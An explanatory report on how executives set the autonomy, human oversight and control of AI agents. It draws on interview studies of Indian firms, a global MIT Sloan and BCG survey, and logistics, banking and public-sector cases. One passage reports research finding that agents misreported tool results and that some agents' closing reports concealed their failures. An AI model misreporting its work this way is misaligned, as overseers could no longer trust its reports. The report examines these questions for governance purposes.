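# How senior leaders interpret autonomy, oversight and control of AI agents

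## What leaders mean by autonomy, oversight and control, and how they have been studied

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to pursue a goal someone has set. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). For each use, someone senior must decide how much the agent may do alone, which of its actions need a person's approval, and how much delay that approval may cause. Since 2025, a small number of studies, mostly based on interviews, have recorded how leaders make these decisions and the reasons they give.

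Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person stepping in. For example, a customer might tell a shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. In one version, the shop's agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the returns policy and drafts a refund for a clerk to approve. In a second version, the agent does the same work but issues the refund without waiting for approval. The second agent has more autonomy, even if the model and returns policy are identical. Reid and colleagues say that autonomy depends partly on the "harness", the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and can include approval checkpoints. The shop could therefore move from the first version to the second without changing the model.

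Oversight means the arrangements by which people watch, check and correct what an agent does, such as a log of every refund or a supervisor who reviews twenty refunds each Friday. Control is the power to limit, stop or reverse the agent's actions, for example with an off switch or a cap that the payment system enforces. A shop can have one without the other. If it has a good dashboard but no off switch, it can see the agent losing money but can't stop it. A hard cap limits the shop's losses, but without a log the shop may never learn what causes them.

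Many writers treat oversight and control as one idea. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), for example, defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Separating the two helps when interpreting executives' answers, since a leader who reports strong oversight may be able to monitor a system but not stop it.

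Three more terms describe a person's role in the payment. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the payment before it takes effect, as the clerk does. With a human on the loop, the agent pays while a supervisor monitors and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent pays and nobody routinely reviews it.

"Human in the loop" is the phrase companies use most loosely, partly because it has meant different things in different fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train the model. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, extend it to people's roles, authority and points of intervention across the whole life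 of an application. IMA India, a business network that interviewed leaders at ten organisations, found firms using the phrase for different arrangements.

An approval threshold is the point, in money, risk or type of action, above which a person must approve. Most shops would probably want a clerk to approve some refunds but not all, so they might require approval for refunds over $200 or for any refund to an account other than the one that paid. Escalation means that the agent passes a case to a person because the case meets a set condition. Crossing the approval threshold is one such condition, and low confidence is another, which Suksakul and colleagues list among the common patterns.

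*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how human review of an agent's actions works. The software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes as the reviewer directed. An agent that meets uncertainty can send a request to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the work and determines whether the request goes to a person. The orchestrator can also start a review itself, for example when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual.

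These conditions are not equally dependable. The payment system can read the amount of a refund, but confidence is the model's estimate, and Reid and colleagues list frequently mis-stated confidence among the ways language models are unreliable. If the shop escalates only low-confidence cases, it will miss the refunds that the agent gets wrong with high confidence.

Decision rights are the organisation's rules on who, or what, may make which decision, and senior leaders have most of their influence through them. The finance director decides who may approve kettle refunds, up to what sum, and who may raise that limit, but she doesn't approve the refunds herself. The consulting firm Deloitte recommends building override privileges and escalation paths into the system itself, and cites the software company Atlassian as a firm that regularly revisits which tasks AI should handle. Leaders can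 also spread the decision over time through staged release, moving a system from test to pilot to full use, with a check at each step and the option to go back. The shop might run the agent on last year's refunds, then on live refunds for kitchenware, and only later on everything.

### Why agents raise the question anew

Some of the difficulties of supervising AI agents also arose with earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) cite research on robotic process automation, software that carries out simple, rule-based office tasks, in which 30 to 50 per cent of initial projects failed.

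In those older systems, a person had written the steps, but an agent works in a loop of planning, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that such a loop might produce. Testing many-step behaviour also takes far more resources than testing single answers. Some of the checking therefore has to happen while the agent is running.

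What overseers have to check has also changed. With a conventional system, the overseer examined one output, such as a risk score. Chatbot output was harder to check, because a long text often has no single right answer, but the text had no effect until somebody used it. Agents, however, may edit or delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data before anyone reads their output. In the second version of the shop, the customer already has the money when the supervisor opens the log. Reid and colleagues describe this difficulty for actions that cross from one organisation to another, which the originating organisation cannot undo on its own and which can be remedied only as fast as people or legal processes allow.

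Reading an agent's closing message is a poor substitute for seeing the steps it took. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of agents that invented tools, called real tools with the wrong inputs or misreported what a tool had returned. Later steps then built on these errors, and some agents' reports concealed failures. For example, a note that a refund complied with policy can look accurate even if the agent looked up the wrong order.

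Developers already use coding agents in work where mistakes could have real consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, of whom 49.3 per cent worked on projects involving sensitive data and 38.4 per cent on projects involving production systems, the live systems that customers or colleagues depend on. The respondents were active users who chose to answer, recruited through a community channel and a paid survey panel, so the percentages probably do not apply to developers in general. Software is also an unusually favourable case for agents, because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast this with legal work, which needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. The success of a level of autonomy in an engineering department is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a legal department.

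*Agent-Native Applications* notes that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating, and that review gets worse when approval requests arrive too often or under time pressure, to the point where staff may approve without reading. Leaders therefore have to weigh these losses against the risks of lighter oversight. Published policies seldom include the reasoning behind that judgement, so researchers have to ask leaders for it.

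### How interview studies work

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies, all of whom had attended a certificate course on AI that the first author coordinated. The sampling was purposive, meaning that the researchers chose people for what they were likely to know rather than at random. Recruiting from the course gave them respondents who knew the subject, but it also made the sample partly one of convenience, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the people they invited did not volunteer, often for reasons of information security and privacy, so the officials who were most guarded about their systems may be missing.

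A semi-structured interview uses prepared questions but lets the respondent raise other matters. The guide that Schmitz and colleagues printed has ten main questions for about half an hour. It starts with the official's role, moves to how the agency runs and approves new digital projects, and reaches agents only at the eighth question, on what would have to change. The tenth lets the official add anything the interviewer has missed. The interviewer may adapt the questions to the respondent, and the guide marks five to keep if time runs short. This flexibility lets respondents give reasons the interviewer didn't expect. But two respondents may not have answered the same question, so it is risky to count their answers.

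Researchers then code the transcripts, attaching a short label to each relevant passage and grouping the labels into themes. Vu and colleagues first gave passages simple labels (open coding), then grouped related labels (axial coding), placing "automation potential" and "workflow optimization" under "benefits", for example. Finally, they fitted the groups into one framework (selective coding). Suksakul and colleagues reduced about 2,300 labels, drawn from interviews with eight experts and the work diaries of two engineers, to four themes over five rounds.

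Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests that agents send them. Two of the researchers coded the first two transcripts together, and a third later recoded two others independently so that the team could discuss differences in how they had coded the same passages.

The same study reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop yielding new ideas. Few new codes appeared after the twelfth interview, and the last two produced none, so the team stopped at 18. Saturation suggests only that more interviews with similar people would add little. Half the people interviewed worked in Sweden, and 13 of the 18 were at companies with more than 500 staff, so interviews at start-ups might have produced new codes. Schmitz and colleagues did not claim saturation, because their agencies were few and varied.

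Interviews of this kind are good for learning people's reasons, since one credible account is enough to establish that a reason exists. They also show how people use terms, including when two firms use the same word for different things, and they reveal conflicts, such as when a compliance team and a project team describe the same approval in opposite terms.

Small purposive samples cannot show how common a practice is. If four out of ten randomly sampled companies said a person approves every payment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. Even that calculation is not valid for a purposive sample. Salerno and colleagues then surveyed 115 practitioners to see how widely the patterns held, but these respondents were also volunteers.

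Interviews also cannot show whether people follow the practice they describe. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment on developers reviewing AI-labelled code, which found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did. Similarly, a chief executive who says that staff review every output is describing a rule that staff may not follow. To learn whether they do, a researcher would have to check the approval logs for how long each request stayed open and how many requests the reviewers refused.

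### The eight cases and their likely biases

The cases below date mainly from 2025 and 2026 and draw on quite different kinds of evidence. Two come from large business projects: a global executive study by MIT Sloan Management Review with Boston Consulting Group, and a set of 154 executive interviews from Amazon Web Services. The case on banks combines HSBC India's account with that of a former executive of Truist, an American bank. The case on AI companies rests on what their leaders said and did in public.

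| Case | Date | Respondents in the main study | Sponsor or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies in India | No date given | Chief officers and senior operational leaders at ten organisations; no count of people | IMA India, from its member companies |
| Global executive study | 2025 | Executives in many countries | MIT Sloan Management Review; Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice |
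| Banks | 2025–26 | HSBC India; one former Truist executive | IMA India, for HSBC India |
| German public agencies | February–March 2025 | 6 officials from 6 agencies | Public research funds and a foundation |
| Executives on approval delays | 2025–26 | 154 executives | Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services |
| Managers and governance heads | 2025 | 22 business-process practitioners | University researchers and SAP, a software company |
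| Staff who answer agents' requests | June–August 2026, then a survey | 18 software practitioners interviewed, 115 surveyed | Universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands |
| Leaders of AI companies | 2026 | Company leaders, in public statements; no fixed sample | The companies themselves |

Executives have reputations to protect, and few will tell an interviewer that nobody checks what their AI agents do. Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, collected written answers from 44 professionals working with large North American organisations and warned that some might reflect company policy instead of the respondent's own view, even though the survey was anonymous. Schmitz and colleagues protected the anonymity of the officials in their study by publishing only combined findings without quotations, but this means readers cannot check the interpretation against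 what the officials said.

The last column of the table matters because several sponsors sell products or services that the answers could help to promote. A cloud company gains if executives see slow approval as the obstacle to using agents. A consultancy gains if they conclude that their decision rights need redesigning, so Deloitte's recommendation on that point deserves caution. Two of the five researchers behind the study of business-process practitioners work at SAP. These interests are more likely to affect whom the sponsors invite and what they ask than whether the answers are true. A finding that goes against the sponsor's interest is therefore stronger evidence than one that serves it.

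Many respondents do not operate the systems they describe. None of the 22 practitioners in Vu and colleagues' study reported practical experience with agentic AI, the vendors' term for systems of this kind, and only ten knew the term. Their answers are expectations, often formed by comparison with older automation. Some also spoke in pairs or groups, where it is harder to contradict a colleague. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study, by contrast, answer the agents' requests themselves. They can describe what it is like to handle a permission prompt after a long afternoon, but they can't explain why the company set the threshold where it did.

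## Ten companies in India: where a human still decides

In interviews at ten organisations, IMA India examined whether a person or a machine is in charge of a given decision. The organisations' fields include finance, pharmaceuticals, logistics, media and agrochemicals, but their leaders reasoned in broadly similar ways. They let AI go ahead when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and keep a person in the process when a mistake could endanger people, breach a regulation or lose a lot of money.

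IMA India describes this as autonomy "in inverse proportion to the cost of an error". The paper measures neither autonomy nor cost, so the safer reading is that leaders allow less autonomy as mistakes become more serious, not that the two are strictly proportional.

The paper is the third of five in a series called *The AI Reality Check*. IMA India doesn't explain how it chose the ten organisations, what it asked their leaders or how it analysed the answers. It also used secondary research, but doesn't mark which statements come from that and which come from the interviews. The paper is undated. The interviews probably took place before August 2026, when the last paper in the series, IMA India's *Renting Intelligence* (2026), appeared. They could be much older, since IMA India's *Mapping the Indian Corporate AI Landscape* (2026), published in July 2026, reports a survey from January 2024.

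The findings may come from fewer than ten companies. IMA India names only two, the media company HT Media and the bank HSBC India, and describes the rest with phrases such as "a large agrochemical company". There are eight names and descriptions in all, but two may refer to the same bank, because HSBC India's policy is also attributed to "a global bank". A reader could therefore mistake one company's view for agreement between two.

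Most of the examples involve AI that forecasts, drafts or analyses. Only the logistics company clearly runs agents, so the study is better evidence of how leaders think about AI in general than of how they think about agents.

### HT Media's four positions

IMA India found Puneet Jain's account of oversight the most articulate. Jain, who runs HT Media's digital business, described a spectrum from complete human control to full automation, with two positions in between.

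| Position | Who does the work | What a person does before the result takes effect | Where HT Media uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete human control | A person | Everything | No example given |
| AI in the loop | A person, with help from AI | Makes the decision | Editorial work |
| Human in the loop | AI | Reviews the result | Technology, including personalisation and advertising products |
| Full automation | AI | Nothing | Some operational tasks are moving towards it |

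The two middle positions are easy to confuse because a person has the final say in both. With AI in the loop, an editor who needs a headline for an article writes it herself, perhaps after asking the system for suggestions. With a human in the loop, the system writes the headline and the editor approves or rejects it. The second arrangement creates a risk of hurried approval, because on a busy evening the editor can publish the finished headline with one click without reading the article.

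Jain's reason for keeping editorial work at "AI in the loop" was that HT Media's credibility comes from what its editors create. Even if an AI system wrote an article without a mistake, HT Media might still lose readers who value the work of journalists, so his concern isn't quite about errors. The four variables IMA India then lists don't really cover this reason.

Jain's spectrum also has no category for a human on the loop. A company using it would have to classify a process that a supervisor watches all day as fully automated, the same as one that nobody watches. This is a serious gap for governing agents, since an agent may take many small actions that a person could monitor but couldn't realistically approve one by one.

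HT Media has several levels of AI autonomy at once, and IMA India found that this was normal. At a global technology company, for example, the finance department has fully automated the process from ordering goods to paying for them, which its chief financial officer called "genuinely touchless". In the same department, people alone decide on financial strategy and on mergers and acquisitions. An executive therefore can't usefully say how autonomous AI is in the company as a whole, only how autonomous it is for a particular decision.

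### The four variables

According to IMA India, four variables explain which decisions companies leave to a person: how serious an error would be, exposure to regulation, whether a person can check the output, and trust built up over time. It says companies don't always name these variables but that they are always present in the companies' reasoning, so the list is partly the interviewers' interpretation. Without transcripts or an account of how the interviewers coded the answers, outsiders can't check whether the variables are always present.

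Respondents most often mentioned the consequences of an error. At a large agrochemical company, AI forecasts demand, and a person validates the forecast before the company places production orders. A bad forecast could waste raw materials, miss the farming season and disrupt supply further down the chain. The company keeps the sign-off even as it becomes more confident in the model's accuracy, which is sensible if a planner's time costs far less than a bad production run. HSBC India reasons similarly when it requires human review of all generative AI output but lets some older kinds of machine learning run alone.

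Regulation can take the choice away from the company. IMA India points out that a company may be stricter than its regulator requires but not more lenient. Its examples include a logistics company that must follow customs rules in dozens of jurisdictions and a pharmaceutical company that submits applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The FDA is still developing its guidelines on the use of AI in submissions, so for now the pharmaceutical company has to judge for itself how careful to be. Its chief executive described the limit as a personal refusal to base regulatory submissions on an AI engine, not as a legal ban. Regulation seems to have made the chief executive cautious without settling exactly where the limit should be.

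At the same company, AI organises and analyses the data for a submission, and a person reviews everything before the company files it. This review works because an expert can compare claims in the submission with the data behind them. If an expert couldn't tell whether the output was right, a review would add delay and a signature but very little safety. In such cases it is better not to use the system than to review its output more closely, and the global bank in the study follows that rule.

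By this test, the agrochemical company's sign-off is weaker than it sounds. A planner can check whether a forecast used the right data and looks plausible beside last year's sales, but nobody can know whether it is correct until the season is over. The planner would probably catch a forecast ten times too high, but might well approve one 15 per cent too high. IMA India doesn't report how often the planners change a forecast, or whether their changes improve it.

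The last variable is trust, which some leaders give as the reason for treating human review as temporary. A large healthcare and consumer products company reviews everything "until everyone feels a little more confident and the process becomes more stable". This sets two conditions, confidence and stability, without a number for either. Unless the company decides in advance what error rate is good enough, and over how many cases, the review could continue indefinitely or end because people have got used to the system.

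IMA India also lists customer credit under trust. A large agrochemical company welcomes AI recommendations on how much credit to give customers, but a person makes the final decision. The chief executive explained that "you cannot leave that judgement completely". This sounds more like a permanent limit than a stage on the way to automation, but it isn't clear whether the chief executive thinks the system isn't yet accurate enough or thinks a person ought to make the judgement. A good year of results may change the first view, while changing the second would take a different kind of argument.

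### One logistics company, two positions

The study's best evidence about agents comes from a large logistics company that handles about 37 million shipments a year. In its North American surface transport division, more than 30 agents work on stages that used to need a person for every shipment. In global forwarding, which arranges international freight, people still do most of the work, although both divisions have access to the same technology.

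An operations lead in India attributed the difference to the data. Surface transport follows standard workflows on a single proprietary system, so what an AI system learns from some shipments applies to the others. Forwarding covers regions with different regulations, customer conventions and working practices, some of which vary even between branches, so a pilot built for one region doesn't transfer to another. The company has to collect and standardise data for each region, and map the exceptions that staff there handle, before it can rely on AI.

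A rough calculation shows that an agent needs less testing when the work is uniform. Suppose the company tests an agent on 1,000 randomly chosen shipments and finds no errors. If all its shipments follow the same pattern, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But if the 1,000 shipments come from 20 regions that each work differently, with 50 from each, the results show only that the error rate in any one region is probably below about 6 per cent. To show that it is below about 0.3 per cent in every region, the company would need 1,000 error-free tests in each, or 20,000 in total.

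Uniform data also helps the people who supervise the agents. If most shipments follow the same steps, an unusual one stands out and the agent can escalate it under a simple rule. In forwarding, however, a step that looks wrong to a supervisor in one country may be normal practice in another.

Data may not explain the whole difference, though, because forwarding is also more heavily regulated. IMA India uses it as an example first of regulatory exposure and then of uneven data. Since the two divisions differ in both regulation and data, comparing them isn't enough to tell how much each factor matters.

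The American freight company C.H. Robinson has published more detail about the same two kinds of work, though its announcements are also marketing. In June 2025, it said it had passed 30 agents and gave a figure of 37 million shipments a year, the same as IMA India gives for its unnamed logistics company (C.H. Robinson, 2025). They may not be the same firm, but the match is close enough that C.H. Robinson shouldn't count as a second, independent case.

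With those cautions, the details fit the explanation about data. According to C.H. Robinson, one agent prices five types of trucking shipment, but ocean freight needed several agents and subagents. To price a shipment from Shanghai, an agent must first work out which of two ports the customer means. Terminal fees differ and change constantly, so another agent checks the terminals' websites every day.

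The company has also had to expand region by region. In 2025 it began using agents to quote prices for part-container ocean freight for customers in the United States and Canada. By October 2026 the agents also served Mexico, Europe, Latin America and Oceania, while customers in China were still in a pilot. In customs work, agents sort documents and extract data, and the company's brokers concentrate on validation and compliance.

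The number of agents a company reports is a poor measure of their autonomy, because it doesn't show how many of their actions a person approves. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, an interview from early 2026, chief financial officer Damon Lee described the company as having 30 agentic tools. In March 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) claimed hundreds of agents. The number may have grown very quickly, or the company may have changed what it counts as an agent.

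Lee also gave FreightWaves a reason for autonomy that is not among the four variables. The surface transport division receives about 600,000 requests for price quotes a year. When staff handled them by hand, about a third were answered too late for the customer or not at all. Lee said an agent now answers all of them, in 32 seconds instead of 17 to 20 minutes.

IMA India's variables mostly concern what could go wrong if AI acts alone, or whether a person could catch the mistake. None covers what a company loses by keeping a person in the process. Without an agent, a third of C.H. Robinson's requests got no timely quote. A leader who considered only the cost of a mispriced quote would miss this and would probably keep the approval step for too long.

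### One phrase, several arrangements

The companies in the study used "human in the loop", "AI as assistant", "review required" and "sign-off needed" interchangeably. IMA India found that some companies had different words for similar arrangements, which is inconvenient but fairly harmless. The more serious problem was that companies used the same words for different arrangements. At one extreme, "human in the loop" meant that a person reviewed every output before anyone acted on it. At the other, it meant that a person was nominally available to handle escalated cases but was rarely called on.

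"Human in the loop" can describe very different levels of oversight. Suppose two insurers each settle 1,000 small claims a day. At the first, a clerk approves every payment. At the second, the system pays automatically and refers about two cases a day to a clerk. Both could say in a survey that they have a human in the loop. But if the system gets ten claims wrong, the first clerk could catch all ten, while the second would see two at most. For the other 998 claims, the second insurer has a human out of the loop, or on the loop if somebody monitors the payments.

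IMA India groups two different arrangements together when it summarises how regulation limits autonomy, saying that people approve final actions and conduct spot checks. Approval comes before an action and can prevent it, whereas a spot check covers only a sample and often comes afterwards. It can reveal that a system is making mistakes, but by then some have already happened.

The consultancy Deloitte adds to the confusion by describing humans in the loop as people who pass work back and forth with AI. This needn't involve any approval, and in Jain's scheme much of it would probably count as AI in the loop. An executive using Deloitte's definition and one using HT Media's could agree to put a human in the loop and then build different systems.

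As IMA India notes, imprecise wording makes comparisons between firms unreliable. If a survey found that most companies keep a human in the loop, readers would still know little about how many actions people review. Imprecise wording also makes it harder for a company to write precise policies. If a board approves an agent on condition that a human stays in the loop, the project team could meet that condition by giving somebody an email address for complaints. The board would do better to specify which actions need approval, who gives it and whether the agent must wait for it before acting.

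IMA India goes further and suggests that clear language and clear governance go together, citing the global bank, HT Media and the pharmaceutical company. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The interviewers apparently judged both the language and the governance from what leaders told them, so an articulate executive would do well on both.

### Does the line move only when trust is earned?

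All ten organisations told IMA India that the boundary between human and machine decisions was moving towards more autonomy and less routine review. The paper ends by claiming that this boundary moves when trust is earned and "does not move for any other reason". There is some support for the role of trust, since the healthcare company ties its reviews to confidence and the global bank moves each system through a controlled trial and a pilot before phased production. But much of the series' own evidence conflicts with the claim that nothing else moves the boundary.

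Regulation is the simplest counterexample. If a regulator requires a person to approve a decision, the company must keep the approval however much it trusts the system. If the regulator drops the requirement, the company can remove the approval the next day, even if its opinion of the system hasn't changed. The regulator may have come to trust the system, but regulators also change rules for other reasons, such as political pressure or cost.

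Poor data can stop a project before trust becomes relevant. IMA India's *Before the Algorithm*, the second paper in the series, describes a large agrochemical company that considered proposals for AI agents in its supply chain. Over 20 years, its staff had recorded data in whatever format they used, and the records were incomplete and spread across disconnected systems. The company could identify this problem without running an agent. It paused the project and decided to rebuild its enterprise resource planning system, the central software for managing things like orders, stock and accounts. It plans to make full use of AI in demand forecasting and supply chain management 18 to 24 months after the migration.

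This may be the same agrochemical company whose planners sign off on AI forecasts, although IMA India doesn't say so. If it is, the planners are presumably checking a limited system or one still in preparation, and their sign-off is weaker evidence of how leaders treat a mature system.

HT Media, by contrast, had spent years bringing its data together in a central store and a single customer data platform before generative AI became a practical business tool. Jain told IMA India that this work made it easier to experiment and quicker to integrate AI. It may also have led HT Media to trust its systems sooner.

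Better technology can also change which decisions are left to people. Before it used agents, C.H. Robinson spent about ten years on digital forms and data exchange, but automated only about 5 per cent of its ocean and air booking requests. The main difficulty was that a customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer might have 50 suppliers. Agents that can read varied requests have now begun to take over this work. The company explains the change by what the software can handle, and doesn't mention staff becoming more confident in the old forms.

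IMA India's claim that only trust moves the line is strongest if these other factors work through trust, as they probably do in many cases. Uniform data lets a company test an agent properly, a better model makes fewer mistakes in the tests, and the results give leaders grounds to trust it. This explains why surface transport moved ahead of forwarding. But if "trust" includes good data, capable software and a regulator's permission, the claim is little help to a leader deciding what to do. The agrochemical company needed to fix its records, and more time in a pilot wouldn't have helped it, or a pharmaceutical company whose regulator insisted on human review.

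The evidence suggests that a record of good results can persuade leaders to allow more autonomy when the law leaves the choice to the company and the data are good enough to test the system. Even then, leaders may still refuse. The agrochemical company, for example, still requires human sign-off despite growing confidence in the forecasts.

The study also offers little evidence that companies have changed which decisions they leave to humans. To show that trust caused such a change, a researcher would need to follow a process over time and record what leaders believed before they relaxed a control. IMA India mostly reports current arrangements and intentions. For example, HT Media speaks of gradually opening up its editorial work, which the paper treats as a direction rather than a commitment. The paper also observes that human review, which began as a temporary safeguard, is becoming standard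 practice in functions where accuracy, compliance and reputation matter. If so, some reviews that leaders describe as a phase may become permanent.

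## A global executive study: is an agent a tool or a co-worker?

Few of the Indian leaders' examples clearly involved agents. In *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) asked about agents directly and on a much larger scale. In spring 2025 they surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries and interviewed 11 executives at organisations such as the oil company Chevron, the software company SAP and the charity Goodwill. They argue that an agent is partly a tool and partly a co-worker, and that existing management methods don't suit something that is both.

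MIT Sloan Management Review, a management journal, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) produced the study jointly. BCG sponsored it, and three of the five authors work there. The authors recommend that companies redesign their processes, decision rights and personnel functions around agents, work that BCG sells. Some of the executives they interviewed, including those from Microsoft, SAP and Alibaba.com, also had something to sell.

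The survey's respondents may not all have been senior. Ransbotham and colleagues call it an executive survey, but they present some results as the views of "employees", and in one question they asked respondents how they felt about "my organization's leaders".

The data are also about eighteen months old, which matters because the use of agents is growing quickly. BCG's *AI Is Reshaping Jobs Faster Than Companies Are Reshaping Work* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of 11,749 workers surveyed said agents were already part of their workflows, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Many people who now work with agents would have been guessing if they had answered the survey in spring 2025.

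### Why an agent fits neither category

A company owns its tools and can largely predict what they will do. It can test a refund calculator, install it and leave it alone, because the calculator will keep working the same way. If the calculator makes an error, the company treats it as a defect and repairs it.

Workers differ from tools because a company doesn't own them and they may have aims of their own. The company manages them through contracts, incentives and supervision. A manager can't foresee everything a clerk will do, so she sets limits, checks some of the work and discusses mistakes.

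A company owns an agent as it owns a calculator, but it can't predict the agent's outputs nearly as well. Ransbotham and colleagues conclude that somebody must supervise the agent much as they would a worker. But supervision takes people's time, and saving that time is usually a large part of why companies use agents.

The conflict gets worse as the work grows. Suppose a clerk at the kettle shop takes two minutes to check each refund that the agent proposes. Checking 200 refunds a day takes roughly one clerk's full day. At 2,000 refunds, the agent may cost only a little more to run, but the shop needs ten clerks to check its work. If the shop stops checking, it saves the clerks' wages but takes on the risk of bad refunds. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, a summary of the study, describes the same trade-off, in which too much supervision cancels the benefit of autonomy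 and too little exposes the company to operational, legal and reputational harm.

Ransbotham and colleagues don't think a company can settle this once for all its agents. They advise varying the degree of control with the risk and revising it regularly. One executive they spoke to already had some low-risk uses running "human-out-of-the-loop", and the American bank Truist ran systems both with and without a human in the loop. This is sensible, but the Indian companies did roughly the same by considering how serious an error would be, without deciding whether AI was a colleague.

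How predictable an agent is also depends on what the company lets it do. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 is fairly close to a tool. If the company gives the same model access to email, the payment system and the open internet, its behaviour becomes much harder to predict. Leaders therefore partly decide whether an agent is a tool or a co-worker.

### What each classification means for control

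If an agent is a tool, it is natural to control it by building limits into the software. Walter Sun, SAP's global head of AI, described a "generative AI hub", a central platform that connects SAP's business applications to different language models. Security, privacy and compliance rules that SAP adds at the hub apply to every application that uses it. Such limits work even when nobody is monitoring the agent, but they block only what somebody thought to block, and an agent may still reach a bad result through a series of permitted steps.

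Sun also compared a specialised agent to a human expert, and a general model to a very large encyclopedia, to explain why SAP adapts smaller models to particular business tasks. A leader can consistently compare agents to people when describing their abilities, as Sun did, and still rely on software to limit what they are allowed to do.

Vibhor Rastogi, who heads AI investments at Citi's venture capital arm, Citi Ventures, took the co-worker view more literally. He said agents should be treated "like coworkers who need to be trained, coached, supervised". But he asked only for "some level" of supervision, monitoring and oversight, which could mean anything from reading a monthly report to approving every action. He was talking about start-ups he considers as an investor, so his answer is an opinion about what agents need and doesn't describe how Citi controls its own agents.

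Margery Connor, Chevron's chief data and analytics officer, described the strictest rule of the three. "We always have a human in the loop", she said, to judge whether the output makes sense. The rule doesn't depend on whether an agent is classed as a tool or a co-worker, since a company might review every output of an unreliable tool or an inexperienced colleague. Connor also said that more than half of Chevron's workforce has access to AI tools and, through them, to agents. The employees who use the tools therefore probably do much of the reviewing, and head office would find it hard to know whether they always do it.

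Shadman Zafar, chief executive of the investment firm Vibrant Capital, has less faith in this kind of rule. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, he calls human-in-the-loop "the French fries of AI governance", meaning that it is comforting but unhealthy. His remark doesn't show that Chevron's reviews are poor, but it suggests asking how often reviewers reject an output, since that would be better evidence of how well the reviews work than the word "always".

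Comparing an agent to a co-worker helps leaders remember that passing a test once isn't enough. Connor said model updates arrive "every couple of months", and an agent may behave differently after each one. Managers already expect to keep reviewing an employee's work, and some executives treat an agent like a new hire on probation.

The comparison is misleading about incentives and errors, though. A clerk who issues careless refunds may lose her job, so she has a reason to ask when she is unsure. An agent has no job to lose, so the shop has to specify when it should ask. Ten clerks will tend to make different mistakes, but ten copies of one agent are likely to misread the returns policy in the same way, so one misunderstanding could affect every refund in a day.

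Owning the agent partly makes up for this. A shop can rerun an agent on last year's refunds, record each of its actions, remove its access to the payment system or restore last week's version, most of which it can't do with a clerk. A leader who took the co-worker idea too seriously might rely on coaching and reviews and neglect these stronger controls.

Ransbotham and colleagues recommend creating an "HR for agents" function and mention the drug company Moderna, which merged its technology and personnel departments. By "onboarding" they mean testing and validating a new agent, by "performance reviews" tracking its accuracy, adaptability and bias, and by "retraining" adjusting the model with new data. Software teams already do these things under other names. The useful part of the advice is that somebody should be responsible for these tasks throughout the agent's life, though that person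 could just as well work in the technology department.

### What the 76 and 250 per cent figures measure

The study's best-known finding is that 76 per cent of respondents see agentic AI as more like a co-worker than a tool. This is weaker evidence about control than it seems, because Chevron, SAP and Citi Ventures show that calling an agent a co-worker or a tool doesn't determine what it is allowed to do alone.

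Many respondents had little experience to base the answer on. Only 35 per cent of organisations had adopted agents, and in its press release BCG (2025) described even these as "exploring" the technology. If all respondents answered both questions, people whose organisations hadn't adopted agents accounted for at least 41 of the 76 percentage points.

In answer to a separate question in the same survey, 26 per cent of respondents described AI's current role in their organisation as an assistant and no more than 13 per cent as a colleague. That question covered AI in general, not only agents, so the answers don't contradict each other. But the 76 per cent may mostly reflect people choosing between two imperfect descriptions when they had heard that agents act on their own.

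The survey came closer to measuring autonomy with three statements about what AI systems do. Respondents said whether each was true now and whether they expected it to be true in three years (spring 2028).

| Statement about AI systems | Agree it is true now | Expect it in three years | Rise in percentage points | Rise as a share of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work with ambiguous inputs | 37% | 57% | 20 | 55% |
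| They work independently from humans | 14% | 39% | 25 | 179% |
| They have decision-making authority | 10% | 35% | 25 | 250% |

The "250 per cent growth" that Ransbotham and colleagues report in AI's decision-making authority comes from the last row, where the share of respondents rises from 10 to 35 per cent. That is an increase of 25 percentage points, or 250 per cent of the starting figure. The row above also rises by 25 points, but its growth is only 179 per cent because it starts higher. A small starting figure makes almost any increase look large in percentage terms, and makes the result sensitive to rounding. If the unrounded shares were 10.4 and 34.6 per cent, for example, the growth would be about 233 per cent.

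More importantly, the survey can't show that AI systems' authority will grow by 250 per cent, because it didn't measure how much authority they have. BCG's press release was also wrong to say that "250% More Respondents" expect AI to have greater authority within three years, because the same people answered about both the present and the future. One in ten said AI systems had decision-making authority, and about one in three expected them to have it by 2028, which leaves around two-thirds who didn't agree with the forecast.

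"Decision-making authority" could also mean anything from choosing which email to answer first to approving a mortgage, so two respondents who both agreed may have had quite different systems in mind.

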